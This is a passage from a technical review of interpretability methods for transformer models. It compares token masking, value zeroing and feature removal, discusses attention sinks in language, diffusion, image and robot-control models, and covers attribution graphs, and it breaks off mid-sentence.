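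The equivalence that Liaw and colleagues prove allows a cleaner test. The experimenter deletes the token in one run and masks it in all layers in another. If the remaining text splits into the same tokens in both runs, any difference between the results comes only from the token positions.

Replacing characters instead of tokens can also shift positions. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) documents this in models of DNA, where a common test replaces letters of the sequence with N. Some of these models merge frequent strings of letters into single tokens, and the added Ns break those strings up. Replacing 20 to 50 letters raised the number of tokens by a factor of 1.28 to 1.67. The count did not change for HyenaDNA, which gives each letter its own token. Differences between models on this test therefore partly reflect how they split the sequence into tokens.

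### Leftover copies

Masking a token only in the upper layers doesn't remove the information that other positions have already read from it in lower layers. *Language-Switching Triggers* studies phrases that make a language model change languages, and tests the effect of blanking the cache entries at the trigger's positions in different sets of layers. Blanking only late layers had no effect. Blanking that began at layer 0 stopped the trigger from working, and adding more layers made no difference. Testing only the late layers would therefore have wrongly suggested that the trigger's tokens didn't matter.

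The vectors of neighbouring words also hold copies of a token's information. Geva and colleagues let the last position of GPT-2 attend to only one word of the subject and masked the rest. The prediction usually survived if the subject's final word was left unmasked, but typically lost 50 to 100 per cent of its probability if that word was masked. The earlier words of a name may be essential for recognising it, but masking them from the last position has little effect on the prediction, because the final word's vector already contains the information they supplied.

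Serrano and Smith found the same problem in older networks. With a recurrent encoder, which passes information along the whole text, they had to remove a large share of the items before the decision changed. They had to remove far fewer when the encoder combined each item only with its immediate neighbours, and fewer still with no encoder.

Masking a window of layers, as Geva and colleagues did, reduces the leakage but does not stop it. Stopping it completely requires masking the token from the first layer, for every query that could attend to it. Sometimes, though, the experimenter wants to study the copies. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) blocks access to an image either while the model processes the question or while it writes the answer, and keeps the keys and values computed before the block. In the second case, the model can still use image information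 already copied into the question's tokens.

### Unfamiliar internal states

Removing a token can also give later layers vectors unlike any they received in training, and the drop in performance then reflects this mismatch as well as the missing information. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because the document's vector would otherwise have shrunk towards zero, which never happened in training. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) warns that rescaling can also disturb a trained model, especially if the masked token held much of the weight.

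Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) report a result in *VLA-Trace* that is hard to explain by missing information alone. They studied π0.5, the same robot-control model as Zheng and colleagues, which reads camera images and an instruction before it generates movements. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, the intact model succeeded in 93.5 per cent of trials. Blocking attention between images and text while the model read its input reduced this to zero. But when they also stopped the movement tokens from reading the text, success rose to 71.5 per cent.

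The second block removed more information, so it should not have helped if missing information had caused the failure. The first block probably left misleading vectors at the text positions, which then affected the movement tokens. On the three other task sets, the second block made little difference or lowered success further. Still, a fall to zero in such an experiment does not prove that the model needed the information the blocked route carried.

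Replacing an activation with its average avoids an obviously strange value but can still erase too much. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) set individual neurons in a text-classification task to their average over Wikipedia text. For one class, this reduced accuracy on the class to zero and lowered accuracy on the other classes by 0.77. Changing the same neurons only when their activation fell in the range linked to the class also reduced accuracy on that class to zero, but lowered accuracy on the others by 0.54. A token's vector also carries many features, and an average replaces all of them.

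Building removal into training would reduce the problem. In *Mask2Cause*, the gates operate while the model learns to forecast, so the rest of the network adapts to partly closed connections. This doesn't help with studying a model that has already been trained.

### Masking in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended masking to many kinds of transformer, and some findings from older models have not held for all of them. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues cancelled the updates that ten consecutive layers made to the subject's vector, then counted how many related words they could still read from it. Cancelling early MLP updates lowered the count by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention updates lowered it by less than 30 per cent. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked whole modules in newer models and found that early attention layers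 contributed more to recall than the MLPs did in models based on Qwen. The two studies used different measurements, but the layers that mattered in GPT-2 may not matter in other models.

The better recent designs also remove something else as a control. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) masks connections in windows of four layers or in all layers, and masks other kinds of connections in the same layers for comparison. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention from the words for one identity to a related cultural item in selected heads. It compares this with masking an unrelated identity and with applying the same masking to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Shi and colleagues report that masking the instruction while π0.5 generated movements lowered the success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 95.9 for masking the images.

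Such controls rule out the possibility that the model would have broken whichever tokens were masked. They do not control for redistribution, because the control tokens may hold much less attention weight than the tokens of interest. A fairer comparison would mask control tokens with a similar total weight in the same heads.

The choice of examples and measurements also limits what a study can detect. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) masks routes in models that process audio, mainly on examples the intact model solves, since a drop is hard to interpret where the answer was already wrong. Those examples can't show a removal correcting a wrong answer. *Back to the Question* (2026) masks distracting images in layers 9 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. It separately counts the wrong answers that masking corrects and the right answers it spoils, which would offset each other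 in a single average.

Relative measurements can mislead when models differ in confidence. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) divides the change in log-probability by the size of the original log-probability, and notes that this makes the same absolute change look larger in a more confident model. For example, a fall of 0.1 is a 100 per cent drop from −0.1 but a 10 per cent drop from −1.

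Some papers claim more than masking can establish. In *IsoNet*, Tvacke, Patel and colleagues (2025) masked attention between muscle and motion signals in a model that recognises hand gestures, and reported that 30.4 per cent of the predictive signal passes through those connections in the later middle layers. Their figure is a relative drop in accuracy, which includes the effects of redistribution, so it isn't a share of the signal. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) masks the tokens of one object class in image-reading models and applies classifiers trained on the intact model to each layer. It attributes any change in the results to the masking, which is reasonable, but the classifiers may also fail because masking produces vectors unlike those they were trained on.

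### Starting from the question

The choice of method should start from the question:

- **What happens if a user leaves this text out?** Delete it. The shift in positions belongs to the answer, because the user's shorter prompt will have it too.
- **What happens if the model has no access to this token?** Mask it in every layer for every later query, and keep the other tokens at their original positions.
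- **Where does information pass from this token to that one?** Mask the connection in a moving window of layers, try several window sizes, and run the all-layer version as well. If only the all-layer version has an effect, the information probably has several chances to pass.
- **How much does the token's content add at the weights the model used?** Zero its value in one layer. To ask this about the whole model, hold the weights fixed in the later layers too.
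- **Does it matter that the token says this and not something else?** Replace it with a plausible alternative of the same length in tokens, and repeat with several alternatives so that the result doesn't depend on one of them.

One removal method is not enough to support a claim that depends on the removed content rather than on the freed attention weight. The experimenter should run masking and value zeroing in the same layer and report both results.

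## Removing a token that receives most of the attention

Masking and value zeroing can differ most when the removed token holds nearly all of a head's attention weight. Such tokens, called attention sinks, are common. According to Zheng and colleagues, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that in several language models the first token receives, on average, more than 30 per cent of the attention in over 90 per cent of heads. That token is often a marker placed at the start of every text, so it carries no information about any particular text.

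### Why softmax favours sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so they cannot all be near zero. Suppose a head attends to earlier mentions of a name and the text contains none. If it spreads its weight evenly, it adds the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream. If it gives nearly all the weight to one token with a small value vector, it adds almost nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes the sum-to-one rule as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks.

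*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that a sink's key works like a bias, because it attracts extra attention score while the token contributes little to the head's output. Even small models develop sinks during training, once they have learned effectively from enough data.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this pattern is useful because it slows the mixing of information between positions. Every attention layer mixes information, and too much mixing over many layers would make the vectors at different positions alike. A head that attends mainly to a first token with a small value vector leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged, so it adds little mixing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the pattern is necessary for tasks in which a model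 must respond to a trigger and otherwise do nothing.

In a long prompt, a sink needs a much higher score than the other tokens to receive most of the attention. If 1,000 other tokens have equal scores, the sink's score must be about 9.1 higher than theirs for its weight to be 0.9. With 10,000 other tokens, the same difference gives it a weight of only 0.47. Experimenters should therefore measure a sink's weight in the prompt under study, because a weight measured in shorter or longer texts may not apply.

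### A tenfold increase in the other weights

Suppose a head assigns weights of 0.9 to a sink token S, 0.06 to token B and 0.04 to token C. Their values are 0.05, 2 and −1, so the output is $0.045+0.12-0.04=0.125$. Masking S multiplies the other weights by ten, to 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, and raises the output by 0.675, to 0.8. Zeroing S's value instead leaves the weights unchanged and lowers the output by 0.045, to 0.08. Masking changes the output 15 times as much as zeroing the value does, and in the opposite direction.

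If S had a value of exactly zero, masking it would remove no content, but the almost inactive head would then write to the residual stream ten times as strongly, in the same direction as before.

A large effect from masking a sink is therefore weak evidence that the model used the token's content.

### Dropping the first tokens of a long text

Researchers first encountered this problem when they tried to run language models on endless streams of text. To limit memory, a model can keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, a method called window attention. Once the text is longer than the window, the model discards the first tokens, which usually include the sink.

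*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that window attention had poor accuracy on a stream of questions. Its remedy was to keep a few initial tokens permanently, along with the recent ones. An ordinary model needed several initial tokens to keep a stable perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token.

The paper also compares two models with 160 million parameters, each trained for 143,000 steps. One was trained with the same learned placeholder token at the start of every text, and the other was trained without it. Their training losses followed similar curves. In streaming, the model with the placeholder performed well when that was the only early token it kept, and its attention concentrated on the placeholder across layers and heads.

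The placeholder is identical in every text, so its original value gives later tokens no information about a particular text. Keeping it must help either by holding attention weight or by adding a constant vector that the model has learned to expect. The streaming results do not show which.

### Sinks in diffusion language models

Removing a sink does much less damage in some models that do not generate text from left to right. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) tested three diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out text over many steps. Every position in these models can attend to every other, and the sinks often move between steps. In LLaDA-8B they tend to fall on punctuation, white space and end markers. In Dream-7B they often start at the rightmost blank and move left.

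The researchers masked the 1, 5 or 10 strongest sinks in each head and layer. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and compared the results with those of Llama-3.1-8B, which generates text from left to right. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Model | Intact | 1 sink masked | 5 masked | 10 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
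| Dream-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| MMaDA-8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, masking one sink reduced Llama's score from 0.66 to zero, while Dream-7B's rose from 0.60 to 0.64. The paper reports that masking one sink causes a loss of less than 1 per cent for all three diffusion models, but Dream-7B lost three percentage points on GSM8K. LLaDA-8B lost 21 points with ten sinks masked.

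The contrast with Llama is large, but the two tests also selected tokens differently. In the diffusion models, the researchers picked sinks by the average attention they received from all positions, while in Llama they picked the tokens that received the most attention from the last position. In a head that retrieves a number from the problem, the top token may be that number, so some of Llama's collapse could come from lost content.

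The timing of the masking may also favour the diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues used the attention at the previous step to choose which tokens to mask, but some sinks last for only one step, so the mask could miss the current sink. They do not report a control that masks other tokens with the same weight.

Their explanation is that a diffusion model fills in only the positions where it is most confident, so if masking a sink makes some predictions less certain, the model can leave those positions blank until a later step. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

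Under the paper's definition of a sink, a token's average attention must exceed that of the others by 3, but an average of attention weights cannot exceed 1. The threshold makes sense if the unit is percentage points, which anyone repeating the experiment should check.

### Sinks in image generators

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, masked the most-attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3, which turns a text prompt into an image over many steps. They identified these tokens separately for each head and step. For each of 553 prompts, they generated one image with the mask and one without it, both from the same random starting point.

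Masking the token that received the most attention in each head of layer 12 lowered CLIP-T, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt, by 0.0005. Wu and Summa had set 0.002 as the largest change they would consider negligible. Scores from two models that predict which images people prefer also showed no clear drop. Tests on SDXL, an older model, also found no clear change in CLIP-T.

The images themselves did change. To test whether masking any token would do the same, Wu and Summa masked either the most-attended tokens or an equal number of random ones, on 64 prompts. They measured the change with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look. Masking one top token gave a score of 0.347, compared with 0.053 for one random token. Masking five top tokens gave 0.436, compared with 0.104 for five random ones.

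This control matches the number of tokens but not their attention weight, so the sixfold difference includes the effect of redistributing more weight and does not isolate an effect specific to sinks.

The small amount of freed weight also helps explain why image quality held up. In layer 12, the strongest token received only about 9.5 per cent of the attention, averaged over positions and heads. If every query gave it that weight, masking it would multiply the other weights by 1.1. The result is weak evidence about masking a sink with a weight of 0.9, which would multiply the other weights by 10.

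When more tokens were masked, one of the preference models did rate the images lower than with random masking, by 0.005 for 10 tokens and 0.020 for 50. CLIP-T stayed stable throughout. Wu and Summa limit their conclusion to scores of this kind, which may miss errors such as a wrong colour or number of objects.

It is also unclear how many of the masked tokens were sinks in the usual sense. Wu and Summa selected tokens by attention alone, whereas Su and colleagues also require a sink to carry little information. Nearly all of the masked tokens (47,999 of 48,000 records) belonged to the text prompt, but Wu and Summa did not establish which were padding and which were meaningful words.

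### When another sink takes the weight

The effect of removing a sink depends on which tokens receive its weight. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten vision-language models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. In many of these models, a few image tokens receive much of the attention to the image regardless of the question. The text contains a stronger sink.

The researchers reduced the scores of the image sinks without masking them. They set the component of each image sink's key along the text sink's key to the median for image tokens, and left the queries and values in the edited layer unchanged. In the four models with clear image sinks and full attention in every layer, most of the freed weight went to the text sink. In InternVL3.5-8B, for example, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose from 0.44 to 0.65.

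When the image sinks were removed, the text sink gained the most attention weight because it already held the most. The image sinks and the text sink both had small value vectors, so the output barely changed. Before removal, the image sinks held 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the size of the attention output. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

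Forcing the freed weight onto the image instead raised attention to the object in question by up to 2.6 times. Accuracy stayed the same, but the output changed more than under the key edit. Masking a sink is therefore a much milder intervention when another sink remains.

The Gemma-4 models were an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited span of recent tokens, and the text sink is often too far back for the question tokens to attend to it. Image tokens receive most of the attention in those layers instead, but their values have ordinary size and dominate the attention output. Editing their keys changed the predicted probabilities much more. An experimenter who classified these tokens by attention alone would wrongly expect their content to be unimportant.

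### From a robot's attention layer to its actions

Zheng and colleagues removed a sink from the robot-control model π0.5 and traced the effect through to the model's behaviour. In layer 1, the marker at the start of the input received 0.78 of the attention, averaged over heads, while the image tokens together received 0.01. The marker's value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with a median of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for text tokens.

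In separate tests, the researchers masked the marker, zeroed its value, and replaced its value with one from another situation while keeping the attention weights unchanged. The table gives the average immediate change in the attention layers, the median change in the planned actions over 15 starting situations, and the number of successes in 250 attempts at five household tasks.

| Intervention on the marker | Immediate change | Change in actions | Successes |
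|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 107 |
| Masking | 5.67 | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value zeroing | 2.96 | 0.238 | 140 |
| Replacement | Not reported | 0.003 | 107 |

Masking changed the actions less than value zeroing did, even though it immediately disturbed the internal computation about twice as much.

The replacement result shows that the marker's value vector hardly depends on the situation, but removing it had a clear effect. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it acts as an approximately constant bias, which later computation depends on even though it carries no information about the current scene. A small value vector can therefore matter when it receives a large attention weight in many layers.

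Value zeroing changed the actions most, but it also raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4), so a large change in output is not necessarily harmful. Masking raised the success rate by 3.6 points, but the interval ran from −1.5 to 8.7, so the true effect may be zero.

In a second run, zeroing the value gave a smaller gain, raising successes from 114 to 129, and halving it gave 128. On five reversed tasks, such as closing a cabinet instead of opening it, zeroing the value raised successes from 99 to 118.

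The gain comes from one trained version of π0.5, and Zheng and colleagues do not treat it as a general property of sinks. They could not explain it. They found one possible clue, a link between the marker's value and the size of the robot's movements, but the link did not appear in a second version. Repeated runs of the same policy differed on 7 to 11 per cent of attempts because the graphics processor does not always add numbers in the same order. The researchers therefore compared each intervention only with the intact model in the same run.

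### Attention weight and importance across layers

The layers where a token receives the most attention may not be the layers where removing it matters. For example, in *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised a single input vector until a language model could reproduce a whole passage from it. They then placed this vector before the original passage and tested the model on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a text continues.

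The extra vector lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent and received 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in some layers. Masking it in any one of the late layers where it received the most attention changed accuracy very little, although the lower accuracy and high attention had made it look like a harmful sink.

The researchers then masked the vector in more and more layers. When they started from the first layer, accuracy returned to normal once they had masked the first several. When they started from the last layer, accuracy stayed low until the mask reached the early layers. The vector therefore lowered accuracy mainly through its effect in the early layers, not through the heavy attention it received later.

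Tarasov and colleagues describe masking as leaving all other computation intact, but the size of each effect also partly comes from attention weight moving to other tokens. The observed difference between early and late layers still holds.

### Designs that change redistribution

Some newer attention layers let a head do nothing without giving its weight to a token. One method adds a learned number $b$ to the softmax as if it were the score of an empty token:

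$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^b+\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The empty term has no value vector, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1. Masking token $j$ still multiplies the weights on the other real tokens by $1/(1-a_j)$, but it also multiplies the empty term's share by that factor. Most of the freed weight then goes to the empty term, where it has no effect on the output.

If the empty term replaces S in the earlier example and has a weight of 0.9, the output is $0.12-0.04=0.08$. Masking B raises C's weight only from 0.04 to 0.043, and the output becomes −0.043. Zeroing B's value gives −0.04, so the two methods give nearly the same result. They would still differ for a real token with a weight of 0.9.

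OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (2025), which Rulli and colleagues cite among efforts to change sinks through training, use a learned term of this kind. The weights on real tokens in these models sum to less than 1 even before any removal, so an experimenter can no longer tell from that sum alone whether the code masked a token or zeroed its value.

Gated attention puts the control after the softmax. The head calculates its weighted sum as usual and then multiplies each entry by a gate that depends on the query. If $g$ is the vector of gates, masking token $j$ changes the gated output by

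$$g\odot a_j(m-v_j),$$

where $m$ is again the weighted mean of the other values. The weights still sum to 1 and masking still redistributes them, but a nearly closed gate makes the result small. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no sinks in models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens, and announced plans to release them. In a gated model, attention weights are a poor guide to importance unless one also takes the gates into account.

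Sigmoid attention converts each score to a weight separately, without dividing by a total, so masking a token removes its contribution and leaves the other weights in that layer unchanged, as value zeroing does. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found no sinks in models with this kind of attention and up to 1 billion parameters. If the code divides the sigmoid weights by their sum, masking a token redistributes its weight to the others.

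### Recognising a sink and reporting its removal

A high attention total is the obvious sign of a sink, but common thresholds need care. Su and colleagues describe a test that compares the total attention each token receives with the average over tokens, with one study requiring 1,000 times the average. Each query's weights sum to 1, so the average total is also 1, and no token can receive more than the number of queries. This means that no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could pass the test at that threshold.

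Adding up attention also gives early tokens higher totals in a left-to-right model, because more positions can attend to them. If every query in a text of 1,000 tokens spread its attention evenly, the first token would still receive about 7.5 times the average. It is safer to look at each head separately, include only the queries that can attend to the token, and compare its weight with an even share.

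The next piece of evidence is the size of the token's contribution, $a_jv_j$, after the output projection. A sink typically has a large weight but supplies a small part of the head's output. The key can provide further evidence. In the seven models with image sinks that Zhang and colleagues examined, similarity to the text sink's key reliably identified those sinks, while the size of the value vector failed in some models. The value is still useful, since the ordinary size of the values in Gemma-4 showed that those tokens were supplying content.

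Replacing the token's value with values from several other prompts, while holding the attention weights fixed, tests whether the token's content depends on the input. If the output stays the same under replacement but changes when the value is zeroed, the token probably supplies a constant, as the robot's marker did.

A report on removing a sink should give the sink's attention weight in the affected heads as a distribution over queries, because an average of 0.5 may come from weights of 0.99 for half the queries and 0.01 for the other half. It should also list the tokens that received the freed weight. If no control token has a similar weight, the report should state this rather than present a random token as an equal comparison.

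Sinks can also distort experiments on ordinary words. A word that comes first in the prompt may act as a sink, which is one possible reason Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first word reduced the probability of the answer so much. Keeping the model's usual start marker and repeating the test with the word later in the text helps separate the effect of the word's meaning from the effect of its position.

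## Removing a feature instead of a token

Masking a token hides everything stored at its position. To test something narrower, such as whether it matters that "Sally" is the name of an aunt, an experimenter can subtract that feature from the token's vector and leave the rest in place. This can still redistribute attention if the token's attention score depends on the feature.

### Finding and subtracting a feature

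One way to find a feature is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal vectors. Mohebbi and colleagues used probes to tell singular from plural. A linear probe takes the dot product of each vector with a learned list of weights. The experimenter scales those weights to length 1 to get a direction $u$, then subtracts $(x\cdot u)\,u$ from the vector $x$.

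A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rebuild internal vectors from a large collection of directions, using only a few of them for each vector:

$$x=\sum_f \alpha_f u_f+b+\varepsilon$$

The activation $\alpha_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ in this vector, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the autoencoder does not capture. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the texts in which they are active. To remove feature $f$, they subtract $\alpha_f u_f$ from the vector.

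The two subtractions give different results when directions overlap. Suppose $x=2u+w$, with $u=(1,0)$ and $w=(0.6,0.8)$, so that $x=(2.6,0.8)$. Subtracting $2u$ leaves $w$, which still has a component of 0.6 along $u$, so a head that reads $u$ will respond to it. Removing the whole component along $u$ also removes part of $w$, leaving $(0,0.8)$. Sparse autoencoders usually have more directions than the vector has dimensions, so some of those directions must overlap.

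### Queries, keys and values

Subtracting a feature from the residual stream at one position just before an attention layer can change that position's query, key and value. To study one of them alone, an experimenter can subtract the feature only from the input to the matrix that computes it.

Removing feature $g$ with activation $\beta_g$ from only the value input of token $j$ changes the head's output at token $i$ by $-a_{ij}\beta_gW_Vu_g$, where $W_V$ is the value matrix. The attention weights stay the same, so this is value zeroing applied to a single feature.

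A score depends on two positions. With $M=W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt d$, which combines the query and key matrices, the score is $x_i^\top M x_j$. Writing both vectors as sums of features gives

$$s_{ij}=\sum_f\sum_g \alpha_f\beta_g\,u_f^\top M u_g+\text{terms with constants and errors}.$$

Each term pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position, and its sign determines whether it raises or lowers the score. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, $M$ also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

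Removing $g$ from token $j$'s key deletes every term that contains $g$ from the token's attention score. For a given query, only token $j$'s score changes, so the formula for a partial change in one score gives all the new weights. The token's score also changes for other queries, by amounts that depend on the features at those queries' positions.

Removing $f$ from the query can change every token's score at once. If $f$ contributes $c_k$ to the score of token $k$, the new weights are

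$$a_k'=\frac{a_ke^{-c_k}}{\sum_l a_le^{-c_l}}.$$

The earlier head has scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the query feature contributes 2, 1 and 0 to those scores, removing it makes all three weights equal. If it instead contributes 1 to each score, removing it doesn't change the weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

### A feature that only attracts attention

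A feature can affect a head's output without supplying any of the content the head passes on. Suppose the same three tokens, A, B and C, have values 0, 2 and −1, so the head's output is $0.49-0.09=0.40$. Now suppose a feature in A adds 2 to A's score but nothing to its value.

Removing the feature from A's key lowers the score to 0. The weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the output rises to $1.15-0.21=0.94$. Token A contributes nothing to the output before or after the removal, so the whole change comes from the increased weights on B and C, although neither token has changed. A calculation based only on the value path would give this feature an effect of zero.

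In a real model, A would probably also have other content. If that content had a value of 1, its contribution would fall from 0.67 to 0.21 when the feature was removed, even though the feature supplied none of it. A drop in a token's contribution to a head's output therefore doesn't show that the removed feature supplied what was lost.

### Normalisation before the attention layer

Most modern models normalise each vector before the attention layer, so subtracting one feature also rescales the others. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, analyse this for RMSNorm. If $x_\alpha$ is the part of the vector that stands for one property, such as the token's position in the text, then a head that reads only this part receives, apart from constant factors,

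$$\frac{x_\alpha}{\left|\sum_\beta x_\beta\right|}.$$

Normalization divides each feature by a quantity proportional to the length of the whole vector, so removing one feature before normalization rescales the others. If the removed feature is perpendicular to the rest of the vector and makes up a share $p$ of the vector's squared length, everything else is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1-p}$. For a share of 0.36, this factor is 1.25.

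Suppose token A contains a feature of that size that the head does not use. If we ignore any learned constants, removing the feature still raises A's score from 2 to 2.5 and its weight from 0.67 to 0.77. The rest of A's value vector also grows by a quarter. If the feature is in the query position's vector instead, removing it multiplies all the scores by the same factor, to 2.5, 1.25 and 0, and A's weight rises to 0.73. Rescaling a query cannot by itself change which token has the highest score, as Menary and colleagues prove, but rescaling individual keys can.

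Their main result is that for different heads to each read their own part of the vector without interference, each part must have a constant length and be perpendicular to the others. The total length is then the same for every token, so the denominator no longer matters. Subtracting a feature reduces the length of its part to zero, which breaks the constant-length condition even in a model that otherwise satisfies it. Replacing the feature with another value of the same length would avoid the problem.

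Menary and colleagues tested sensitivity to vector length in small transformers that they trained to add numbers. Weighted by attention, 90 per cent of the vectors that heads attended to in their main model had lengths within 20 per cent of the median. They multiplied the lengths of queries, keys and values by random noise. Noise of 1 per cent in every layer lowered accuracy by 10 per cent or more. Most of this loss came from heads that spread their attention over several tokens. Among heads with concentrated attention, 1 per cent switched to a different token when the noise reached 11 per cent.

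Removing a perpendicular feature rescales the rest of the vector by 11 per cent if the feature makes up about 19 per cent of the vector's squared length. The comparison is rough because a removal at one position is not random noise. Menary and colleagues did not observe interference between real features, and tested only small models on one task.

They also trained models that normalise queries, keys and values after applying the matrices. In that design, a head's key depends only on the parts of the vector that its key matrix uses, so features need only be linearly independent. These models were nearly as accurate as those with the usual design on familiar problems (91.0 per cent against 91.4), but less accurate on more complex sums (46.8 per cent against 66.7).

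An experimenter can prevent the rescaling by holding the normalisation factor at its original value. This isolates the feature's contribution, but the result differs from what the model would compute from the edited vector.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features in a prompt lead to a particular output, hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. To build them, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features that imitates the MLPs' outputs. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An earlier paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also used sparse features to make the value and MLP paths linear in GPT-2 Small.

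For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output. With the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, every feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, and is shown as a connection in the graph. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs and lets researchers test them by setting features to chosen values.

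Because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs leave out any effect a feature has by attracting or repelling attention. The feature in the three-token example would have no connection through that head. Ameisen and colleagues may have found a real case in an 18-layer research model that completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suggest that it acted mainly through the attention weights.

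The graphs were less informative for other prompts. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly shows information passing from option B but not how the model picked B. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

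### Attributing a score to pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added the missing part in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and expanded each attention score into a sum of terms, one for each pair of features, as in the double sum above. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs raised or lowered the score most.

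To decide which heads to examine, they also calculate a head loading for each connection between features in neighbouring layers, which is the part of the connection that passes through a given head. The loading is the product of both features' activations, the match between them through the head's value and output matrices, and the original attention weight. It measures what the head passes on at the observed attention weights, while the pair terms help explain how those weights arose.

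In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads with high loadings responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" in the score calculation only, in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The value path still contained "Sally", so the result supports the claim that these features affect the answer by directing attention.

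This test needed as many heads as it did partly because other heads compensated. When the researchers held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suggest that later heads otherwise start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

The method also works on queries. Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est* ("the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". Weakening "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads made the model predict "petit" and other French words for "small". Weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

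Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found some heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others that do so when they don't. When they lowered a "yellow" feature and raised a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention to "banana" fell in the first kind of head and rose in the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

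These are case studies of individual prompts, so they show that the method can find a mechanism that matters, but not how often it does. Some tests also steered features negatively. A large enough negative step not only removes the feature but also pushes the vector in the opposite direction, which may have a larger effect than removing the feature alone.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the method explains attention scores but does not directly explain attention weights. A token may receive most of the attention because a feature has lowered the scores of other tokens. The pair terms for those other tokens are available, but a researcher has to look through them by hand. The number of terms is also a problem, since a single score has around 10,000 pairs when about a hundred features are active at each position.

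Many pairs of query and key features can also contribute to a token's attention score at once. When Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" after an earlier mention of "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" in the query matches a feature for "token after 'Mary'" in the key. Features for the names of aunts and uncles form a second matching pair. If one pair's features are removed, the other pair can keep the token's score high, so a small effect is not good evidence that the removed pair was irrelevant.

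Switching to autoencoders on the residual stream also made connections through the MLPs nonlinear, so they are harder to interpret and may be specific to the prompt. In the multiple-choice case, the expansion showed heads attending to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. But reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not fully trace how the model had recognised the correct answer.

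### Comparing a score with its competitors

Another way to deal with competition is to build it into the measurement. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the parts of a vector that cause a head to attend to a particular token. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as the token's score minus the average score of the others. For a query that reads $n$ tokens,

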